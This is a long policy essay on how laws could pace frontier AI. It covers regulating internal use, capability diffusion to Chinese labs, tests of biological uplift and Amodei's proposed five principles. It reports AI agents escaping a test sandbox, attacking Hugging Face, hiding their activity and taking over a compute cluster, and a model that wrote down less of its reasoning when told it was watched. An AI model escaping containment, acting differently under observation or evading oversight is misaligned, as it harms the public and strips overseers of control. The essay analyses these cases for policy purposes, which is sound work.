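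There are reasonable arguments against regulating internal use. A company can identify, monitor and dismiss the employees who use an internal model, but it can't do the same with millions of anonymous customers. If ordinary experiments required government paperwork, companies might run fewer of them, including safety tests. Kwon and Casper accept that too broad a rule could discourage useful research. These arguments are more convincing when the main danger is misuse by strangers than when it comes from the model itself or the company.

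### The Hugging Face incident

In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the danger came from the models themselves. They escaped their sandbox, attacked outside services and took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, according to IFP. OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21.

California's SB 53 probably didn't require a prompt report of the incident. It applies only if the model's training passed 10^26 operations, and many powerful models in 2026 stayed below that. Even for models above that threshold, the law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there are no reports of either. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. It exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI had designed this test to elicit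 hacking, so the company might have had to report the incident, depending on what the agents did to hide their activity.

New York's law wasn't due to take effect until January 2027. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model involved. But OpenAI could argue that the models were still in testing, which the AI Act exempts, and that it had not put them into service in the EU.

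Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." The breach began in a structured test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover a similar incident.

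The AI Risk Evaluation Act wouldn't have done much better, because its ban on deployment would have applied only after a model left the developer's custody. Officials could have requested the model's code and weights before then, but they would have needed a reason to ask.

The FRONTIER Act fits this case best. It defines a critical safety incident to include any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is injured or it happens during a test. If the model was large enough, OpenAI would have had to report the incident within 72 hours of learning about it. It is less certain that the commerce secretary could have issued an emergency order, because the secretary would have had to conclude that the agents might cause a catastrophe.

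California later sued OpenAI without relying on a release. According to a November 2026 report in the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A report within three days would have helped the government respond, but it would not have kept the agents in the sandbox. A law meant to do that would have to regulate dangerous tests themselves, for example by requiring an outside party to check the sandbox before the agents start. The requirement would have to be light enough that it doesn't lead companies to test less.

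### How a capability spreads

Once one company's model can do something, others usually follow, even if that company never releases its model. Training gets cheaper every year. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls tenfold a year, roughly the recent improvement in software efficiency, the wait for a developer with a smaller budget is:

years = log10(original cost / developer's budget)

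If a capability first cost $1 billion, a developer with $100 million could afford it after one year, and one with $1 million could afford it after three. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, like the leading Chinese labs, would need about 14 months, which is close to IFP's estimate of 13. The formula assumes that followers learn of the same improvements as the leader, and it ignores falling chip prices, which would shorten the wait.

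Distillation shortens it too. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects defenses against distillation to hurt some Chinese companies first in post-training, where they use other models' outputs to improve existing ones. Limits on computing power would have more effect on the large pretraining runs behind their flagship models. The importance of distillation is disputed, and Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, says its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture.

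80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, and that most Chinese companies release their best models as open weights, which anyone can download. Developers around the world adapt these models. About 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face now start from a Chinese one, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. A dangerous ability that an American company offers only through an app could therefore be free to download about half a year later.

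The gap between open-weight models and the frontier may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that the gap was three to six months, and suggests that new chip controls and defenses against distillation could widen it to nine months.

American release rules have little power over the followers. DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of the computing power at which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act begin to apply. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would by default extend to later models trained largely on the outputs of a restricted one. But it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly worked with them, so it would not stop a foreign rival that had copied the model on its own.

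### The adaptation buffer

In an April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner called the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Toner, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET and a former OpenAI board member, argued that governments can't keep a capability from spreading for long without very intrusive controls, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She said they should use the buffer to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software or improving the detection of new diseases.

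Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking skills alarmed Washington, shows how long a buffer might last. Anthropic held the model back from February to June 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that the American think tank IAPS expects a Chinese model of similar ability by February 2027, while a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu has promised one before the end of 2026. If IAPS is right, the buffer will last about a year, and Anthropic's delay took up the first four months.

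Those months help only people who know the capability exists. A company can patch its own systems in secret, but hospitals and power companies can't prepare for an attack that nobody has told them about. If companies had to report dangerous capabilities only at release, the public would lose the early part of every buffer. A longer delay before release would make this worse unless the company warned defenders or gave them limited access in the meantime.

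A buffer also helps only if people can build a defense in time. Software companies can fix many flaws in a few months, but building a vaccine factory takes much longer. Toner's argument is therefore more reassuring about hacking than about a new pathogen.

### What a release delay would do

Holding models back for longer tests isn't pacing by ChinaTalk's definition, but it could still slow down other developers, who would have fewer new models to learn from.

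The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch AI counts from public release, but American companies often have their best models for months before that, so ChinaTalk estimates that the true gap is about two months longer. ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans at all. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from distillation, but companies also pick up ideas from rivals' researchers and can buy last season's training data at a fraction of the original price.

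Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese rival matches it in October, seven months after the release. If the American company instead waits until September, the rival has only a month to learn from the model before October and will probably take longer to match it. ChinaTalk concludes that long delays would roughly preserve the true American lead and might widen it. The estimates behind this are rough, and they depend on followers having no other good way to learn about the model, though spies can steal an unreleased model and researchers talk about their work.

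Companies can get part of this benefit without any delay by making released models harder to copy. OpenAI says that after it strengthened its defenses, testers who tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. These defenses are weakest for programming, according to ChinaTalk. Customers can see a coding agent's edits and commands, and a rival can train on them and check the results by running the code. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automated AI research, so withholding a coding agent would deprive rivals of more than hiding its reasoning does.

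Delaying release also has drawbacks. In August 2026, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that releases were slowing while companies kept using their newest models to improve the next ones. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* reports Patel's view that the gap between private and public models was growing as a result, and that open-source developers were finding it harder to catch up. A longer wait for open-source copies is the purpose of the rule for someone worried about biological weapons, but a reason to object to it for someone worried about a single company gaining too much power.

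Governments have already delayed releases, with mixed results. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out an approval process, and that this slowed things down. The process has since become more like registration and mostly involves showing that models comply with censorship rules. In the United States, the Trump administration took Anthropic's Claude Fable offline in 2026, and the policy analyst Dean Ball described the situation as a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime." The FRONTIER Act would replace such ad hoc decisions with emergency orders, which would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

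ChinaTalk's distinction between delay and pacing also needs a small qualification. A company that can't sell its newest model has less revenue with which to attract investment and buy more chips. Calero thinks taxes on deployment would slow capabilities a little for this reason. The effect would be indirect and hard to predict, so a government that wanted slower progress would do better to limit research.

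### Taxing wider deployment

Laws on releasing AI usually treat release as a single event, after which a company can serve any number of customers. For some harms, such as unemployment, the amount of use matters more than the release date.

Calero's tax on deployment, which would rise with a model's capability, is meant to address this kind of harm. It assumes that weaker AI mostly helps people do their jobs, while stronger AI is more likely to replace them. If so, the tax would slow replacement without making useful assistants more expensive. It would also raise money just as governments were collecting less from taxes on wages.

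Calero isn't sure the assumption is right, since automation can also create new kinds of work, and would use evidence to settle the question. If job losses depended on how much businesses use AI and not on how capable it is, a flat tax would be better. If even very capable models didn't replace many workers, there would be no reason for a tax.

Calero is less confident about this proposal than about a cap on research, for two reasons. First, officials would need a reliable way to rank models by capability, and simple measures such as the computing power used per question are poor guides. Second, open-weight models limit how high the tax can go. Suppose a business pays $5 to have a frontier model do a task. It could run an open model on its own computers for $4, but the result would be worth $6 less. Switching would leave the business $5 worse off, so it will pay a tax of up to $5 on the frontier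 model and switch if the tax is higher. As open models improve, the highest workable tax falls, and a tax on hosted models can't slow job losses that open models are good enough to cause.

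## Which activities a rule on biological uplift could cover

A tax on deployment suits harms that grow with the total use of AI, but a biological attack could come from a single user. A rule to prevent such an attack has to consider how much a model would help that person. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much the model raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other help available.

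How much uplift a model appears to provide can depend on what it is compared with. Most studies compare people using AI with people who have only the internet. A developer might prefer to compare its new model with models already on the market, which would make almost any release look harmless. If each generation raised a user's chance of success by 30 percent, no single release would add much, but after five generations the chance would be 3.7 times as high (1.3^5). A rule that measured uplift against the internet without AI would count this cumulative increase. But it would also restrict some models that add nothing to what anyone can already download, so regulators would need both comparisons.

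Uplift also depends on who gets the help. Suppose 1,000 novices each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack, and ten experts each had a 1 in 100 chance. Each group would produce 0.1 attacks on average. A model that tripled only the novices' chances would add 0.2 attacks. One that doubled only the experts' chances would add 0.1, but those attacks might be much deadlier. Nobody knows the real numbers, so a rule that considers only one group could miss the larger danger.

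Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a threshold for each kind of help. "CB" stands for chemical and biological.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them obtain and use a known kind of weapon | Replaces one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new kind |
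| Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5.1 | May have the ability, so Anthropic treats it as if it does | Does not have the ability |

### Question tests and expert panels

The least expensive way to look for uplift is to ask a model questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent.

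The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask colleagues. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out a complete attack. Anthropic's recent models all score far above the experts, so a regulator would learn very little from another high score.

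Anthropic also asks specialists to work with a version of the model without safeguards and rate its help from 0 to 4. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4, which would mean rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Of three chemistry experts, two thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. With panels this small, one person's opinion can change the result.

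A later exercise with Mythos 5.2 used harmless research problems. In one, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below CB-2. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but wanted to know what result would have crossed the threshold. A statute would need to specify that result in advance. The exercise also had no comparison group, and a statute would need better evidence than participants' guesses about how they would have done without AI.

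### Trials with and without AI

Two studies published in February 2026 did have comparison groups, and their results were very different.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. On the virology test, novices scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, which was better than the experts. Models working alone usually did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

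The written tests involved no lab work and had only ten participants, who each answered many questions. The participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent).

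AI may still have helped, since people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to more than a doubling. Experts and forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

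The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. Because they were novices, their results don't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

Bad advice from the models, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, may have held participants back. An analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models frequently gave participants wrong advice. If this was a large part of the problem, better models could provide much more uplift to equally unskilled novices.

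The choice of test could therefore decide when a rule takes effect. Both studies used models from about the same period, but a legislator relying on the computer tasks would have concluded that AI greatly helps novices, while one relying on the laboratory tasks would have found no clear effect. Laboratory trials are closer to the actual harm, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it six months later, when companies had newer models. A more practical rule would use question tests to trigger precautions and laboratory trials to decide whether to relax or tighten them.

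### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

In May 2025, before either study appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule out that the model gave dangerous help. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was Anthropic's own trial, in which AI notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The stricter level added security for the model's weights and safeguards against misuse for weapons, but didn't require Anthropic to stop training. OpenAI and Google also increased their precautions that year, for similar reasons.

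Anthropic did much the same with the higher threshold in June 2026. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It therefore restricted some legitimate but risky biology research as well as obvious weapons work, and kept those restrictions for Mythos 5.1.

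Critics can fairly say that this makes the official threshold less important than the company's discretion. gentic.news argues that measurement gaps bias companies toward finding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, and suggests intermediate warning levels. Precautionary safeguards reduce the harm from that bias, but only if the company chooses to adopt them.

Companies usually respond to biological thresholds with safeguards and security because an attacker would still have to use the model and do the laboratory work. A company can interrupt that process without stopping training.

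A halt would also give up a lot of useful science. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the information used to create a bioweapon can also help create an antidote or vaccine. And stopping work on the next model does nothing about the one that has just crossed the threshold.

Self-interest may also explain why companies chose safeguards over a halt, since they wrote these thresholds themselves and safeguards let them keep selling their models. OpenAI made the same choice for hacking when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level in that field, with stronger protections. A legislature could reasonably also require a halt if a company can't secure the weights or its safeguards keep failing.

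### From a capable model to an attack

First, a rule could cover who gets to use the dangerous ability. Anthropic sells one model both as Fable, which anyone can use, and as Mythos, which has looser restrictions for vetted customers. Such a rule would miss people who lie about who they are and people with real credentials but bad intentions. According to enikos.gr's Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis, Anthropic blocked several users who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons. Some worrying requests appeared to come from foreign state laboratories, whose staff might pass an ordinary check of scientific qualifications.

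A rule could also set a standard for the safeguards on the general version. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting around safeguards. But many of the questions excluded openly hazardous material, so the safeguards may not have been designed to block them, and the models were from 2025. A better test would have outside attackers try to get answers that the safeguards are meant to block.

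Safeguards can also block too many harmless requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a reduction of about 85 percent in how often biology questions sent users to a weaker model. Fable had been switching users even when they asked everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A rule that measured only how many dangerous requests got through would encourage companies to block nearly all of biology, so regulators should also measure how many harmless requests get blocked.

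Neither kind of rule would stop someone from stealing the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a thief would get the model without the protections that make Fable safer. As part of the duty to secure the weights, a rule could require outside experts to try to break in, though their tests would not cover methods of theft they hadn't thought of.

Some insiders may not need to steal anything, because they already work with helpful-only versions, as Anthropic's testers did with Mythos 5.1. A rule could limit who may use such versions and require the company to record every conversation. Misuse by a biosecurity tester would still be hard to detect, because the job involves asking dangerous questions.

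Releasing a model openly removes all of these controls. A rule could require developers to test an open model as an attacker would use it, with its safeguards stripped out and extra biological training added, and prohibit its release if it failed. The rule wouldn't apply to copies that people had already downloaded or to models from countries without such a rule.

### Specialized biological models

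The rules so far have concerned general-purpose models, which mostly produce text and code. Biological design tools learn from data such as DNA sequences and protein structures, and can propose new ones. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed bacteria. These viruses don't infect people, but they show that a model can design a virus that doesn't exist in nature.

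Biological design tools may help different people than chatbots do. A chatbot can explain a procedure to a novice, while a design tool is most useful to someone who already knows what to ask for and how to build the result. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks that chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on biological risk so far but that this could change as models built for biological research develop.

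Models trained mainly on biological sequences also need much less computing power than frontier models. President Biden's revoked 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for them, which an H100 chip would need about 28,000 hours at full speed to reach. If chips ran at 40 percent of full speed and each rented for $3 an hour, the run would cost around $200,000, which many universities and small companies could afford.

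Even this low threshold could miss useful models. A model with 7 billion parameters that read 300 billion letters of DNA would take about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, an eighth of the threshold:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22

The word "mainly" creates another gap. Suppose a developer spent 5 × 10^25 operations on a general model, a tenth of them on biological sequences. The biological part would have been 50 times the order's lower threshold, but that threshold wouldn't have applied because most of the data wasn't biological. The total would also have been below the general threshold of 10^26. A rule could close this gap by counting the biological training separately.

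Lowering the threshold further would cover more models that only help design drugs or crops. A rule could instead cover tools based on what they can do. RAND found 1,107 AI tools for biology and examined 57 of the most advanced, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). Two experts graded each tool on how well it could serve specific kinds of misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it, which produced a red, amber or green rating. This method measures the danger much more closely than a count of operations does, but it takes scarce experts a lot of time, and they would have to repeat the work as tools improved. Regulators could use compute and the type of data to decide which tools deserve a full review.

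### General models joined to biological tools

A general-purpose agent could operate a biological design tool for someone who doesn't know how to use it. Neither might seem especially dangerous alone, as with the two models Ball and Ramakrishnan imagined. A rule could require developers to test their agents with the best biological tools available, and to test them again when a much better tool appears. It could also restrict an agent's access to sensitive tools until the testing is complete.

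General models can also increasingly do some of the specialized work themselves. On a test of predicting and designing biological sequences, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of leading human specialists on average, according to *Section 2* of an unofficial summary by hugobowne. A legal distinction between "general" and "biological" models will therefore become harder to apply.

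Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is so far no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials or made a pathogen without human direction. The more immediate concern is an agent that saves a person from having to learn several difficult skills.

### Training data as the covered activity

A rule could instead restrict the data developers train on. For example, it could require a license to train any model on specified sensitive biological data, however little computing power the developer used. This would cover small models that compute thresholds miss, and it would apply before a model had the dangerous ability. Developers have sometimes restricted training data voluntarily. For example, Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

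Removing data from training also helps if a model's weights are stolen or openly released, because nobody can extract information that the weights never contained. But someone who has the missing data could add it back by fine-tuning the model, and a general model with internet access could look up published information. Data controls are therefore most useful for information that isn't public, such as new experimental results that link genetic changes to how dangerous a pathogen is. A rule could cover the laboratories and database operators that hold this information as well as AI developers.

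The list would be difficult to write. Data on how viruses spread can help researchers choose vaccines, and a model might infer some of the excluded data from related organisms. Inspectors would also have to search trillions of words for dangerous passages in a general-purpose model's data, though they could check a specialized model's data much more easily. A narrow list that experts updated often would harm research less than a ban on virology data, but it would leave more gaps.

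### Access for legitimate scientists

Scientists who study dangerous diseases need many of the abilities a company would want to keep from attackers. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organizations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for the less restricted model through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic developed its biology access program with the US government. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users for advanced capabilities.

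A rule could turn these programs into a common standard. Companies might have to confirm an applicant's identity and employer, check that the laboratory can do the proposed work safely, and approve particular projects instead of unlimited use. Without a shared standard, an applicant rejected by one company could apply to a less careful competitor. Companies would also need a way to warn each other about suspicious applicants, and honest applicants would need a way to appeal.

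Scientists without a well-known employer, including some in poorer countries where outbreaks are common, are the most likely to be denied access by vetting. A public body could sponsor them. Vetting also provides little information about what people do after they get access, so the rule would have to require monitoring.

Monitoring conflicts with the privacy that drug companies expect for their research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system that stores data in infrastructure the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention. Those terms are for Fable, but vetted laboratories may want similar ones, and an investigator might then have to ask the suspect for the evidence. A rule could let laboratories hold their own records but require copies that the laboratories can't alter and officials can open with a court order.

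### Controlled release, no training or better defenses

Many people at AI companies favor controlled release. Amodei wants the law to prohibit people from using AI to produce biological weapons and companies from letting their users do so. His proposal covers use, so a company could still train a model capable of helping produce these weapons if it prevented users from misusing it that way. The weak results from the wet-lab trial support this approach for now, but it depends on companies keeping the weights secure and on open models not catching up.

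The alternative is to forbid training the ability at all. This has a clear advantage, because safeguards can fail and a company can't take back stolen or published weights. It is a reasonable rule for a specialized model whose main purpose would be to make viruses more dangerous. It is much less practical for general models, because their biological skills come partly from broad scientific knowledge and reasoning, and current models already have many of those skills. To be sure of withholding the skills useful for weapons, a developer would probably also have to withhold skills useful for medicine.

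Others would concentrate on defenses outside AI companies. RAND thinks no single safeguard is enough and recommends several layers: restricting access, screening orders for the ingredients of a weapon, detecting misuse, and preparing to respond. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. These defenses can work even if the attacker uses a foreign or stolen model. But screening can miss dangerous orders, and vaccines take time to make, so these defenses would reduce the harm from releasing a dangerous model but wouldn't make the release safe.

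The disagreement is partly about what has prevented attacks until now. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that works on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism. If a shortage of motivated people is the main protection, better chatbots may change little. If some motivated people lack only knowledge, access to models matters a great deal. If they lack materials or laboratory skill, governments can do more by watching suppliers and laboratories. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, thinks a large-scale biological incident is possible within a year.

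A government has to choose a rule before this argument is settled. Controlled access and DNA screening are worth having under any of these views, and neither requires slowing progress in general AI. The case for restricting training is strongest for a specialized model that its developer plans to publish, because access controls can't protect anyone after publication and the restriction would affect relatively little other research.

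## Covering onset, deployment or both

Limits on release reduce the risk from biological uplift much more than the risk from automated AI research, so people disagree about when a pacing rule should start to apply, depending on which hazard worries them more. It could start when a dangerous ability first appears or when a model reaches many users, or it could impose different duties at each point.

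### The argument for starting at onset

People who want the rule to apply from the onset of a capability argue that a model can cause harm before its release, that thieves can steal its weights as soon as they exist, and that nobody can undo a release. If these claims are right, a rule that starts at release will sometimes come too late.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence for the first claim. The damage was small, but Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with the same poor alignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

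Extra time may also be more useful after onset than before it. Amodei thinks calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to deceive people or act as coherent agents, and researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models have many of the faults that researchers need to study.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposed an early rule of this kind. It described a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress and the warning signs that a model is approaching it. Companies that saw the signs would pause development unless they already had certain protections.

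One argument against covering onset is that weights on a secure server hurt nobody until someone runs or steals them, so a rule could cover security and internal use and let training continue. This is a good argument against halting every training run at onset. It is less convincing against a duty to contain the model, because companies also run models to train and test them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had given them ordinary work.

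The claim about release is strictly true only of open weights, though withdrawing a hosted model doesn't remove the copies that rivals have trained on its outputs.

### The argument for starting at wider deployment

The opposite position also has three premises: most harm requires users, tests before real use are misleading, and limits are most burdensome when they come early.

The second premise draws on experience with other products. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that developers have to try products such as self-driving cars in real conditions and learn from how they fail. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects, so AI is already slowed somewhat outside the laboratory. Anyone who accepts this would rather manage a gradual release than stop a model because of a laboratory test.

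Early limits sacrifice more benefits than limits on release, because a company that abandons a training run loses everything the model could have done, while a condition on release can target one dangerous use. Fist and Khan warn that slower progress could delay new cures and cheap robotic labor. Elon Musk has given a more practical reason to focus on release. He endorsed Amodei's call for pacing but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

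The premise about users is wrong for automated AI research, where the users are the company's own staff and agents. Supporters can reasonably reply that internal use should count as deployment, but the rule would then lose much of what makes release an attractive starting point, including a date that outsiders can see.

Unreliable tests are also a reason to be careful about release, because it is risky to give millions of people a model that may be unsafe. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading what it wrote.

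A company could reduce that risk by releasing the model to a small group of customers first. This would reveal common failures, but probably not rare and catastrophic ones. If one user in 100,000 would try to cause a disaster with the model, a pilot with 1,000 customers would have about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, while a release to 100 million people would include about 1,000 of them.

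### The argument for covering both

Someone who wants a rule to cover both onset and deployment can accept parts of each argument. Different hazards arise at different stages, and regulators learn more about a model as it moves through them, so the early duties can be fairly light. A company might have to secure the weights from onset, keep the new model out of AI research for a while, and prove before release that its safeguards work, without having to halt training.

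*The Frontier Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines catastrophic risk broadly enough to cover both onset and deployment. The definition includes the development, storage, use and deployment of a model. Including storage matters because a thief could do great harm with a model that its developer had never used.

The main difficulty is that officials must be able to carry out every review the law requires. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework in which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could go ahead with the release if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore be limited by the agency's staff and tools. Adding reviews at the start of training and of internal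 use could triple the agency's work.

Much of the evidence would carry over from one review to the next, and only a few companies build frontier models, so the real increase would probably be smaller. If legislators made a model wait whenever the agency was late, a shortage of inspectors could cause a pause nobody had decided on. This is a good reason to require only a few reviews and to keep the early ones simple.

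### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposal of November 2026 is the fullest attempt to cover both onset and deployment. It goes well beyond his position in June, when he argued, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likewise gave the government power over deployment, though it also called on developers to secure their whole development environment.

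By September, Amodei was convinced that more was necessary, because AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly through AI helping to build AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both dangers can arise without a release, which is probably why his November proposal also covers training and internal use.

The proposal applies to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) describe the five principles.

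| Principle | What it would require | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model and publicly disclose serious incidents | Start of training, start of internal use, and release |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test for biological, hacking, loss-of-control and other national security risks, and the government can block models that pose an unacceptable risk | Training, internal use and release |
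| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly an employee's access check that safety practices are adequate and work as described | Throughout |
| Speed limit | A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve future ones | After training |
| Pacing | Authorities can block a model that reaches certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security | Training and deployment |

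The second and fifth principles would both let officials block a model, but on different grounds. Under the second, they would have to find that the particular model posed an unacceptable risk. The fifth would let them block a model whose protections fell short of the safety standard for its level of capability, even if nobody had found a specific danger in it.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes an earlier version of this idea from Amodei's September essay. Once a model reached a defined capability threshold, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it. An agency would probably set such thresholds, since Congress can't revise them as fast as models improve.

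The duty to disclose "serious incidents" would also need to define that term carefully. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and that four years later the incidents it covers still had no settled definition.

Amodei would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. To keep China from catching up in the meantime, he would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centers, and crack down on theft and distillation.

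He doesn't think voluntary commitments are enough, because one company that breaks them can endanger the public however careful the others are. The companies' own policies support his concern. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to allow weaker requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a bill. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything that passes.

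### Too weak, or too much trust in regulators

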